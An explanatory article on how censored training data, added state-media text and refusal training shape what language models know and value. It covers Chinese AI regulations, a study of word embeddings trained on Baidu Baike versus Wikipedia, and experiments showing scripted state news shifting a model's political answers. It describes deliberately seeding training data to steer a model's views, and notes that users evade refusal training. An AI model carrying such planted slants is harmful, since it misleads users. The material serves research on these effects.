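# Censored Training Data and Refusal Training: Two Ways to Shape What a Language Model Knows and Values

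## Where training data and refusals act on a model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, and its developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Either step can keep the model from stating a particular fact or view. In the first, the writing can lack that information because the developer removed it or a government had already suppressed it. In the second, the developer can leave the writing unchanged and train the model to decline. Users may see identical results, but the two methods leave different information in the model, which affects what anyone can later find there or recover.

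Three chatbots could fail for different reasons to answer a question about what happened in Beijing in June 1989, when the Chinese army killed civilians while clearing protesters from the area around Tiananmen Square. The first runs on a model whose training text contained nothing on the subject, and it may just as easily make up an answer as say it doesn't know. The second runs on a model that learned from ordinary text, including accounts of the killings, and that its developer then trained to reply that it can't discuss the matter. The third runs on a model that would answer, but the operating company has put a separate program in front of it that recognises the question and returns an error.

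Some chatbot services block questions or answers outside the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese services in March 2025, asking each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They decrypted the traffic between browser and server to find where each failure occurred. When they asked about Tiananmen Square in Chinese, four of the services (Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi) blocked the question in all five tries, before any search or answer began. We can't learn anything about the models from these blocks, because the models never received the question. In another case, Qwen's model answered "Who is the leader of China?" with a reply that named Xi Jinping. The reply reached the user's computer, but the service displayed a content warning in its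 place.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the token that came next slightly more probable. It minimises the sum of −log p(next token | preceding text) over the whole corpus. Removing a document removes its terms from the sum, so the model is no longer trained to predict those particular sentences, though it may still learn the same facts from other documents. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

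Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. As Ablove and colleagues outline it, the developer usually first trains the model on examples of correctly followed instructions, then uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that match the developer's preferences. Refusal training happens at this stage. The developer pairs forbidden questions with polite refusals, or rewards the model for refusing, until a refusal becomes the most likely reply. This procedure does not directly train the model to forget the underlying facts, and experiments are needed to determine whether it forgets them.

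The training methods that teach a model to refuse can also teach it to give an approved answer instead, a practice known as narrative steering. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, draws this distinction for Chinese models between simple reactive censorship and "information guidance", the Communist Party's official policy of shaping public opinion.

Inference-time filters act only when the finished model is running. Some inspect the user's question and others inspect the model's answer, but neither kind changes the model's parameters. An operator can switch them on or off without retraining, and someone who downloads the model does not get the operator's filters. Ablove and colleagues argue that Chinese companies need these filters because users keep finding wordings that get around refusal training, which makes it too unreliable for a strictly enforced law.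 For anyone studying what a model has learned, the filters are mostly a nuisance, because it is easy to mistake a test of the chat service for a test of the model.

### Facts, associations and values

Failing to say what happened in 1989 looks like a gap in factual knowledge, but a model's associations and expressed values can also change while its factual knowledge stays the same. An association is how strongly the model links a concept with other words, including words of praise or blame. For example, it may link "protest" more closely with "courage" or with "chaos". An expressed value is a stable tendency to judge, recommend or frame things in one direction. Measuring one takes many prompts, because a single lopsided answer may be chance. A model could give the date and place of the 1989 events correctly and still side with the police on nearly all of a hundred questions about strikes,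 marches and petitions.

What a model knows and what it values can change separately. If a developer deletes every account of one massacre, the model may lose the event but keep its general picture of street protest, which rests on a vast number of other documents. Training on a corpus full of official editorials might change that general picture while leaving the model's knowledge of the massacre intact. Whether censoring the data "works" therefore depends on what it is supposed to change.

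### Three ways to shape the data

The most familiar way to censor training data is to remove text, which leaves a filtered corpus. All the large developers do some of this. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how governments and companies could misuse alignment methods, lists the routine steps: dropping duplicates, personal information and boilerplate; blocking unsafe or adult sites; and counting "dirty words" to catch sites that the block lists miss. Crude rules like these work tolerably on names and events, but a viewpoint has no fixed vocabulary, so removing one requires a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise it.

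Text may also never reach the developer. Pan and Xu point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that, after decades of online censorship, material about protests and other collective action is largely absent from Chinese digital text. A company that scraped all of that text without filtering it would still train on a censored corpus. It would have no record of any deletion, and its engineers might not know that anything was missing. Foreign developers have the same problem because they collect the same Chinese pages.

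Someone can also add favoured text to the training data. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models, which Ball and Hackemann cite as a case of the state supplying data directly. Favoured text can also enter without the developer's cooperation, because state media publish in bulk on the open web and scrapers collect it. Osmonbekov (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, describes a study in *Nature* that found state-controlled media in AI training data and evidence that it can influence answers about China. Added text changes the proportions of the data without deleting anything, so it is likely to affect associations and values more than whether a fact is present at all.

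"Data-level censorship" means shaping a model by censoring or filtering its training corpus, whatever the purpose. A safety team that wants a model ignorant of nerve agents and a ministry that wants it ignorant of a massacre can use the same keyword lists, classifiers and refusal training. Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools" for this reason. They reserve the word "misuse" for applications that violate recognised human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of everyone else. The moral difference is real, but the training procedure is the same, so an experiment on dangerous biology can be relevant to political censorship, although the two subjects may be spread very differently through the corpus.

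### Both routes in Chinese regulation

China regulates training data and refusals under the same rules. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to laboratories that keep their models in-house. Under Article 4, services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources and to work to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If a model produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the provider to stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Services able to sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms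 with the state. According to official statistics quoted by Pan and Xu, 238 services completed this step in 2024.

None of this contains a number. The numbers came in February 2024 from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, set thresholds that a company can check before it files. A national standard with the designation GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), succeeded it on 1 November 2025 and kept the figures:

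| What the assessor examines | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A data source, before and after collection | Reject it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Training data, checked by hand (at least 4,000 items) | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by keyword or classifier (at least 10% of the total) | At least 98% clean |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates |
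| Test questions for general output | At least 2,000; at least 90% of sampled answers clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; it refuses at least 95% of those sampled |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500; it refuses at most 5% of those sampled |

Training data is "clean" if it is free of 31 listed risks. The list begins with subversion of state power and harm to the national image, and also includes terrorism, pornography, discrimination by sex or age, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy. A single filtering requirement covers all of them. CSET's editors note in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the Georgetown University research centre's translation of a draft companion standard, that "safety" here covers both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Party rule.

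The 5% limit applies to a source as a whole, and a source can be an entire website. A news site that devotes a tenth of its pages to forbidden politics is therefore excluded entirely, and the model also loses its permitted material, such as football reports. The sampling thresholds are looser than they look, since a corpus of a billion documents could pass with 20 million that the company's own keyword lists and classifiers would flag. Many of those would concern copyright or privacy, and filtering may lower the number, but a company can comply without removing everything about 1989. Ablove and colleagues consider complete exclusion effectively impossible at this scale.

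TC260-003 also barred developers from training on any information that Chinese law blocks, which tied the corpus directly to the country's internet censorship. The data section of GB/T 45654-2025 has no such clause.

The last row of the table requires that the questions a model should answer cover China's political system, its history, its ethnic groups and its "heroic martyrs", among other things. A company therefore can't comply by having its model refuse every question about China. The model's answers also have to pass the content test, so the rules favor narrative steering over blanket refusal. Companies seem to do much more in practice than the written rules require. Ball and Hackemann relay a report that the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts for the model to decline, about half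 of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party.

A companion standard for training data, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), requires developers to filter all known risk content out of fine-tuning data (roughly, the data for post-training), but allows a few per cent to remain in pretraining data. It also recommends a "value alignment" check on fine-tuning data, including text that another model generated. Developers who use foreign text must include a "reasonable proportion" of domestic text in the same training batch, which is a mild, official form of adding favoured material.

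It is harder to establish how far companies obey. Most of the figures in the table are in an appendix to GB/T 45654-2025 marked "for reference", and the standard's English translators doubt that the state can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry. But the regulator does intervene at both levels. According to its own account of a campaign from April to July 2025, quoted by Pan and Xu, Baichuan gave up questionable data sources and wrote stricter rules for web crawling, while other firms improved the models they use to block political and pornographic content. Enforcement of China's AI rules intensified again in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), though mainly because of the labelling of AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

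### Is filtering deeper than refusal training?

Ball and Hackemann rank the points of control by how deeply each one changes a model. They rate pretraining filters "fundamental" because a model cannot generate information absent from its pretraining unless post-training or the conversation supplies it. They rate post-training "persistent" but shallower, since it alters the parameters but further training can remove the change and adversarial prompts can get around it. They rate inference-time control "superficial". The methods also get cheaper in that order, from retraining a whole model to editing a hidden instruction. This suggests that a censor with enough money would filter the pretraining data, but would train refusals if it needed results quickly.

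The ranking is plausible but remains a hypothesis. It comes from a position paper, and the ratings are its authors' judgement. They can cite earlier work on attacks against post-training as evidence of its weakness, but they report no experiment that suppresses the same subject by both routes and compares the results. Both halves of the ranking are open to doubt. Filters miss some material, and the exception for information supplied in conversation is wide, because four of the five services that Ablove and colleagues tested usually searched the web before answering, and a model could pick up a missing fact from a search result. The Psychological Defence Agency also found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the information guidance in them. If that guidance came from post-training rather than the training data, post-training is less shallow than the ranking implies,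 but the agency's finding alone does not establish where it came from.

The hypothesis makes two predictions that an experiment can check. A filtered model should need a lot of further training before it produces the missing fact, while a refusing model should need very little. Researchers who examine the models' internal activity should also find the fact in the refusing model but not in the filtered one. Both predictions concern facts, and Ball and Hackemann's reasoning about absent information applies less clearly to associations and values, which a model can pick up from text that never mentions the suppressed subject.

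## How a censored encyclopedia changes word associations

The first direct test of how a censored corpus affects a model's associations came before chatbots. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared the models that one learning algorithm produced from Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia that operates under China's censorship rules, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. These models are far simpler than chatbots and can't answer questions, so nobody could have trained them to refuse. Any political slant in them has to come from the text or from quirks of the algorithm.

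### Words as positions in space

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers (300 in this study) that work like coordinates. The algorithm, Word2Vec, starts with random coordinates and moves through the corpus a few words at a time, adjusting each word's coordinates so that they predict the neighbouring words slightly better. "Purse" and "handbag" may rarely appear in the same sentence, but both appear near "leather" and "stolen", so the adjustments move them close together. "Airplane" has different neighbours and ends up farther away. If an encyclopedia mentions protest mostly in passages about disorder, Word2Vec will therefore place "protest" near "chaos", even if no sentence in the encyclopedia calls protest chaotic.

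Researchers measure how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Developers at the time routinely downloaded ready-made embeddings and used them to build other programs, such as news recommenders. An association learned from an encyclopedia could therefore end up in software with no political purpose.

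### The two encyclopedias

Wikipedia's editors can stay anonymous and their changes appear at once, while Baidu Baike's editors must register under their real names and have every change reviewed before publication. On pages about national leaders, politics or the military, editors may cite only government outlets such as Xinhua and the *People's Daily*. The site also prevents some pages from being created. When Yang and Roberts tried to create entries for the "June Fourth Movement" and the activist Wu'erkaixi, it returned an error.

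*Who's the Boss?* (2013), an earlier survey by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, looked up 5,143 search terms, some sensitive and some merely popular, in Wikipedia and two mainland Chinese encyclopedias. It found no Baidu Baike page for the June 4 incident, the Falun Gong religious movement, the democracy manifesto Charter 08, or the dissidents Wei Jingsheng and Bao Tong. Baidu's page on the artist Ai Weiwei had 2,000 characters, compared with 20,000 on Wikipedia, although Baidu's articles in the sample were typically longer than Wikipedia's.

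None of those gaps proves censorship on its own. The matching script also reported the film *500 Days of Summer* as missing, because Taiwan and the mainland use different titles for it. A locked page isn't proof either, since Baidu had barred ordinary editors from changing its pages on beef and gout as well as those on Mao Zedong and "democracy".

Censorship has also shrunk Chinese Wikipedia. China has blocked the whole Chinese-language edition since May 2015, and Yang and Roberts, citing earlier research, put the loss at about three million page views a day. After a previous block in 2005, even editors outside China contributed less because they had fewer readers. By 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, sixteen times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, and developers of Chinese language models were increasingly using it. The block thus indirectly made Baidu Baike, the censored encyclopedia,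 the more attractive source of data.

### How the association score works

Yang and Roberts used embeddings that other researchers had trained on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm and published. They compared these with a third set, trained on *People's Daily* articles from 1947 to 2016, as a sample of official language.

The researchers chose ten categories, each with a list of target words. The list for collective action, for example, includes "protest", "petition", "sit-in" and "hunger strike". They expected Baidu Baike to be less favourable than Wikipedia to freedom, democracy, elections, collective action and people the Party denounces, and more favourable to social control, surveillance, the Party itself, major events in the Party's history and the leaders it praises.

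They then measured against two lists of positive and negative words. The propaganda list has 16 words for stability and prosperity and 16 for turmoil and decline, because the Party likes to present its own system as stable and Western democracies as chaotic. The general list comes from a Chinese sentiment dictionary and contains positive and negative words of every kind.

For a target word *t*, a set of positive words *A* and a set of negative words *B*, the score is

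s(t, A, B) = mean of cos(t, p) over every p in A − mean of cos(t, q) over every q in B

The subtraction matters because "stability" and "chaos" occur in similar sentences, so a political word tends to be fairly close to both. Only the difference shows which one it is closer to.

An example with invented numbers may help. Suppose that in an open encyclopedia "protest" has a cosine of 0.20 with "stability" and 0.16 with "prosperity", and of 0.14 with "chaos" and 0.10 with "decline". The two means are 0.18 and 0.12, so the score is +0.06. In a censored encyclopedia the cosines are 0.12 and 0.08 for the positive words and 0.24 and 0.16 for the negative ones, which gives 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. Two more words complete the category:

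| Invented scores | Protest | Petition | Sit-in | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open encyclopedia | +0.06 | +0.16 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Censored encyclopedia | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

The gap between the means is −0.08. Dividing it by the standard deviation of all six scores, about 0.10, gives an effect size of −0.8. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

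With so few words, a large effect can still arise by chance, and a permutation test measures how likely that is. The six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Five of these give a gap at least as negative as −0.08, so the p-value is 5/20, or 0.25, which is too high to be persuasive. Yang and Roberts ran the same kind of test on their longer word lists, counting only gaps in the direction they had predicted.

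Yang and Roberts had to make the embeddings comparable before scoring anything. Word2Vec starts from random numbers, so the first coordinate in one embedding does not correspond to the first coordinate in another. This by itself does not affect the score, which uses only angles within one embedding, because rotating the whole space leaves those angles unchanged. But if all the words sit in a cloud far from the origin, the angles between them shrink and every cosine looks high. Yang and Roberts corrected for this by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They also kept only the words that both embeddings contain, which removed six target words. The comparison therefore excluded any name that censors had removed so completely that it was missing from Baidu Baike's embedding.

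### What the embeddings contained

The table gives the effect sizes, with p-values in brackets. A minus sign means that Baidu Baike or the *People's Daily* is less favourable than Wikipedia.

| Category | Baidu Baike, propaganda list | Baidu Baike, general list | *People's Daily*, propaganda list | *People's Daily*, general list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 (0.01) | +0.06 (0.60) | −0.29 (0.11) | −0.51 (0.01) |
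| Democracy | −0.50 (0.05) | −0.56 (0.03) | −0.40 (0.09) | −0.97 (0.00) |
| Elections | −0.27 (0.13) | −0.33 (0.05) | −0.43 (0.04) | −0.91 (0.00) |
| Collective action | −0.66 (0.00) | −0.09 (0.34) | −0.81 (0.00) | −0.10 (0.34) |
| Denounced figures | −0.91 (0.00) | +0.50 (0.99) | +0.44 (0.91) | −0.06 (0.41) |
| Social control | +0.70 (0.04) | +0.68 (0.01) | +0.82 (0.01) | +0.58 (0.03) |
| Surveillance | +0.09 (0.32) | +0.73 (0.00) | +0.31 (0.06) | +0.84 (0.00) |
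| Communist Party | +1.05 (0.02) | +1.39 (0.00) | +1.39 (0.00) | +1.22 (0.00) |
| Historical events | +0.14 (0.19) | +0.27 (0.01) | +0.29 (0.08) | +0.22 (0.04) |
| Praised leaders | +0.59 (0.00) | +1.17 (0.00) | +1.51 (0.00) | +1.29 (0.00) |

Fourteen of the twenty comparisons between the encyclopedias are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, two of them barely. About one would be expected by chance. On these measures, the biggest differences are in how favorably the encyclopedias treat the Party and its leaders. The differences over democracy and protest are smaller.

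On the propaganda list, elections, surveillance and historical events show no reliable difference. The historical events category combines the Long March with the Great Leap Forward and June Fourth, so opposite effects may cancel out. Freedom and collective action differ clearly on the propaganda list but hardly at all on the general one, so an auditor who used only the general list would have missed the effect on protest. Baidu Baike seems to link protest specifically with instability rather than with bad things in general, which roughly matches the Party's own message.

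The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, mostly differs from Wikipedia in the same direction as the censored encyclopedia does, and often by more. This is despite the encyclopedia being written by users and including articles on pop stars and skin diseases. But the newspaper is an imperfect comparison because it belongs to another genre and much of it dates from Mao's time.

### Hostile text and missing text

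The table's results for people the Party denounces seem contradictory at first. They score −0.91 on the propaganda list, the strongest negative result for Baidu Baike, but +0.50 on the general list, where Baidu Baike is more favorable to them than Wikipedia is. In the *People's Daily* the signs are reversed, and neither result is significant.

Yang and Roberts suggest that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for their names to become firmly associated with anything. They counted the pages that link to each of 18 such figures. Wikipedia had more than Baidu Baike for two thirds of them, despite being a sixteenth of its size.

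This is probably part of the answer, but a lack of text alone would predict a score near zero for Baidu Baike, not a lead of +0.50 over Wikipedia. The lead also doesn't look like noise. The test counted only gaps unfavourable to Baidu Baike, so a p-value of 0.99 means that almost every random shuffle was less favourable to Baidu Baike than the real data. Wikipedia's articles may explain the lead. The dictionary's negative words include "subvert" and "open fire on", and a sympathetic article about a dissident's trial for subversion would push the name towards such words. A name with almost no text in Baidu Baike would then score higher by comparison. Checking this would require each encyclopedia's own scores, but Yang and Roberts report only the differences.

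The −0.91 may come from other people on the same list. Besides dissidents such as Liu Xiaobo, it includes Lin Biao and the Gang of Four, whom the Party blames for much of the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, and two former presidents of Taiwan. Official sources contain plenty of material about these other figures. Lin Biao and Jiang Qing, a member of the Gang, had locked Baidu pages in Citizen Lab's survey, while Wei Jingsheng and Bao Tong had none.

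A censored corpus can therefore affect a name in two ways. It can supply hostile text, from which the model learns a hostile association, or it can supply almost no text, which leaves the name's vector close to its random starting values. The score does not distinguish these cases well. To use invented cosines again, a person whom the corpus both praises and condemns at length might score 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and a person whom it barely mentions might score 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. Ordinary articles could make up for missing text, but a developer who wants to shift a hostile association has to outweigh the text that produced it.

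Missing text is also a problem for the censor. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people under repression hold back what they think, which leaves less useful information for the systems a government might train to watch them. Yang and Roberts write in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that text from freer countries can partly make up for this.

Rare words cause another problem, which nobody had clearly identified for this kind of test in 2021. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) found that embeddings tend to group frequent words with positive ones and rare words with negative ones. In American social media data, this alone produced apparent hostility to Black names wherever the names were uncommon. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) showed that if "he" becomes rare enough in a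 corpus, one popular algorithm rates "war" and "battle" as more female than "hostess". *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that word frequency also affects bias measurements made with Word2Vec, and that a simpler measure based on word counts largely avoids this.

Yang and Roberts's score doesn't correct for word frequency. If Baidu Baike mentions the Party more often than Wikipedia does and mentions elections less, some of the gaps in the table could arise without any difference in how the articles describe either one. Frequency can't easily explain all of the gaps, since it would have to lower the score of "freedom" on one word list but not on the other. A gap caused by frequency would still come from the corpus and carry over to any program built on the embedding, but it would be wrong to read it as a record of what Baidu's editors wrote about elections.

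### Equal accuracy, different errors

To see whether these associations affect a practical task, Yang and Roberts built programs that label news headlines as positive or negative. They hand-labelled about 5,000 random headlines from a Chinese news app and trained every program on these labels, varying only the embedding that turned the words of a headline into numbers. To test the programs, they collected more than 12,000 other headlines from Google News in the summer of 2020, each containing one of their target words, and labelled those too. The main analysis left out the neutral headlines.

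The choice of embedding hardly changed overall accuracy. The best of three types of classifier, a small neural network, labelled 82.84% of the test headlines correctly with the Baidu Baike embedding and 81.60% with the Wikipedia one. The other two types also did very slightly better with Baidu Baike.

However, the two embeddings led to different errors. The simplest classifier rated headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action more negatively with the Baidu Baike embedding than with the Wikipedia one, and headlines about praised leaders more positively. The Baidu version labelled "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" negative, while the Wikipedia version and the human labellers labelled it positive. The Baidu version also labelled a headline about a Chinese garrison commander's tough stance on Hong Kong positive, while the Wikipedia version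 again matched the human label. The Wikipedia version made errors too, such as giving a positive label to a headline asking whether freedom was to blame for "cancel culture", which the humans and the Baidu version labelled negative.

An accuracy test misses all this because it counts every error equally. Imagine two classifiers that each label 82 of 100 protest headlines correctly. The first wrongly marks 15 favourable headlines as unfavourable and 3 unfavourable ones as favourable, while the second makes 3 and 15 of those errors respectively. A news feed that promotes favourable stories would show too little protest coverage with the first classifier and too much with the second. The problem would be even harder to detect in an ordinary sample of headlines, which would mostly cover topics such as sport, cars and celebrities. A developer who chose between these embeddings on accuracy alone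 would choose the censored one.

The size of the effect depends on the classifier. For headlines about freedom, the estimated shift is −0.13 with the simplest classifier, −0.06 with the second and −0.04 with the neural network. The neural network's differences on democracy and elections are not significant at the 5% level. When Yang and Roberts put the neutral headlines back in, its differences on freedom and collective action also lost significance, while those in favour of the Party and its leaders remained. They describe their conclusions as "largely intact", which is fair for the simplest classifier but generous for the neural network, the best one. A stronger model may learn enough from the labelled headlines to override part of what it gets from the embedding, although neutral headlines are also harder to label and add noise.

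### Other differences between the encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of censorship from the other differences between the two encyclopedias. The largest share of Chinese Wikipedia's readers and contributors came from Taiwan, according to Citizen Lab. People who vote in competitive elections may well write about elections more warmly, regardless of censorship. Baidu Baike is also much bigger and covers different topics.

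No uncensored version of Baidu Baike exists for comparison, and it is hard to imagine one, because censorship affects who becomes an editor, what those people have read and what they are willing to write, long before a reviewer sees a page. Yang and Roberts regard Wikipedia as the closest available substitute. Their results show that swapping one encyclopedia for the other in training produces different political associations, in a pattern that fits censorship. How much of the difference comes from reviewers deleting material is unknown. In later experiments, researchers avoid this problem by adding state media to a language model's training data themselves.

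### Repeating the test on language models

Modern language models are harder to test this way. They compute new numbers for a word each time it appears, based on the sentence around it, so "protest" has no single position to measure. Many companies also keep their models' internal numbers private.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, came closest to a repeat by building embeddings from language models' answers. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they asked seven Western models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about more than a thousand subjects that China censors or treats as sensitive, among them 500 political prisoners. They wrote each request in both simplified characters, used in mainland China, and traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, with otherwise identical wording. They then converted all the answers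 to simplified characters, trained one embedding on each set, and measured how close the subjects were to 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives.

They then added the two averages, whereas Yang and Roberts had subtracted one from the other. The sum measures how strongly the answers associate a subject with any opinion, favorable or unfavorable, so it is better for finding missing associations than hostile ones. GPT-4o and both Claude models associated the subjects with significantly less opinion in simplified characters. The other four models showed no such difference. When the researchers asked in English for an answer in one script or the other, none of the seven showed a difference.

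The Claude models showed the same gap on a control set of ordinary nouns, so their result may only reflect how the two scripts differ in general. That leaves GPT-4o as the one clear case. Ahmed and colleagues also scored the sentiment of the answers directly. Four of the seven models gave significantly blander answers to requests in simplified characters, though two of the four also differed on the control nouns. For example, when asked about the Uyghurs in traditional characters, ChatGPT described camps, surveillance and genocide. In simplified characters it said nothing hostile about Uyghurs but left out most of this, describing music, festivals and farming and ending with "some tense relations" between Uyghurs and Han Chinese.

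This study's evidence about training data is less direct than Yang and Roberts's. Ahmed and colleagues don't know what the companies trained their models on, and they note that cultural differences or the amount of text in each script could explain some of their findings.

Another approach puts the association test into the prompt. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) gave eight chat models a list of words and had them write one of two names or groups beside each. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an even split. The models showed systematic stereotypes on this test but little bias on standard benchmarks that use more direct questions. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models in English and Spanish and found the same contrast. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but they tended consistently to pair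 negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". Letting a model reason before it answers reduces some of these biases but not others, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

These tests concern social stereotypes, but the method would work just as well with "protesters" and "police". It would need two models that differ only in their training corpus. Training such a pair was cheap for word embeddings but is very expensive for chatbots. The method would also be poor at detecting missing text, because the model has to write something beside every word. A model that had never read about a dissident would still produce a full set of pairings, and if it paired words at random, it would score about the same as a model with balanced views.

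## How state-scripted news in training data changes a model's answers

An experimenter can choose the Chinese texts, train copies of one model on them and compare the answers, instead of comparing two existing encyclopedias. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this in the third of the six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. In the other five, they looked for the same kind of text in real training data and for signs of its influence on commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

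State-coordinated media is news that a government has scripted or curated, whichever outlet prints it. The researchers had two collections of it. The first holds 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers, both commercial and Party-run, printed between 2012 and 2022 from scripts that central authorities had sent them. An earlier project had picked these out of about ten million articles by statistical prediction, so some are probably mislabelled. The second holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

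### State media in the training data

For the first study, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The Chinese part has about 189 million documents. The researchers split each document into overlapping runs of five words and again used the cosine to measure how similar two documents' runs were. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 85.6% of them involved copying, and the other 94.8%.

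About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that name political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

The paper puts the total at 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but it counts the total by matching copied passages and the Wikipedia documents by web address. When the researchers ran the same text matching on a similar number of Wikipedia articles, the ratio fell to about 12, which is still large.

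Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matches share just a few passages with an official article, and the researchers think standard official phrasing has spread across the Chinese internet. Their list of news sites may be incomplete, but blocking every site on it would still leave most of this material in the corpus.

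OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so finding this text in an open dataset doesn't prove that their models learned from it. The second study tested the models directly. The researchers selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other was under 40% of the longer text's length. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved the rates.

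Official slogans are formulaic, so a model might guess the ending without having seen it. To check this, the researchers collected the endings that follow each opening in a sample of web pages and computed their entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of each ending. Entropy is 0 if an opening always leads to the same ending, and it rises as the endings become more varied. The state phrases had a median entropy of 0.836, compared with 0.002 for the ordinary web phrases, which include many disclaimers and copyright notices. The official phrases were therefore harder to guess, and memorisation is the better explanation. *Memorization Evidence*, a rerun on the project's website, found higher rates in newer and larger models. But a model can complete a slogan without the slogan having any effect on its other answers.

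### Training one model on three kinds of Chinese text

Ideally, researchers would train a large commercial model twice from scratch, with and without state media. They can't afford to, and the companies keep their training procedures secret. Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. It had seen very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media. Separate copies learned to predict the next token in one of three corpora:

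- Scripted news articles.
- Unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, which the researchers matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length.
- General Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched only by length, after the researchers had removed documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400. To keep costs down, they used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They then trained every version on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English, so that it could answer questions.

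The test had 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the new version's answer with the original Llama's, which had received the same instruction training, and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra pretraining had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the new version's answer about half the time.

After 6,400 scripted examples, it won almost 80% of the time. Those examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. The unscripted news and the general web pages also raised the rate, but less.

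The comparison with unscripted news helps isolate the effect of scripting. Training on thousands of Chinese newspaper articles might make a model more favorable to China because it learns more Chinese, or because newspapers everywhere report politics in a formal and respectful tone. Unscripted articles would have those effects too. They also come from the same press, under the same censors, and cover roughly the same subjects in the same years. The additional shift from scripted articles must therefore come from something particular to them, most likely their wording.

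The match is only rough, because the researchers used categories as broad as "business and finance" and "local politics". Scripted articles may still spend more space on Xi Jinping's speeches, for example. The control also understates the state's total influence, because both sets of articles come from government-controlled media and the difference between them shows only what scripting adds.

After all 64,000 examples, the models gave very different answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?"

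| Extra pretraining | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy |

The order of the models was less clear on other questions. When asked whether local elections in China are fair and just, the model trained on scripted news answered that they are and praised the government's strict oversight. The model trained on unscripted news was more critical than the original Llama, mentioning unfair rules and government approval of candidates. The model trained on general web pages called the elections fair and described a nonexistent multi-party system. The average over all 144 questions is better evidence than any single answer.

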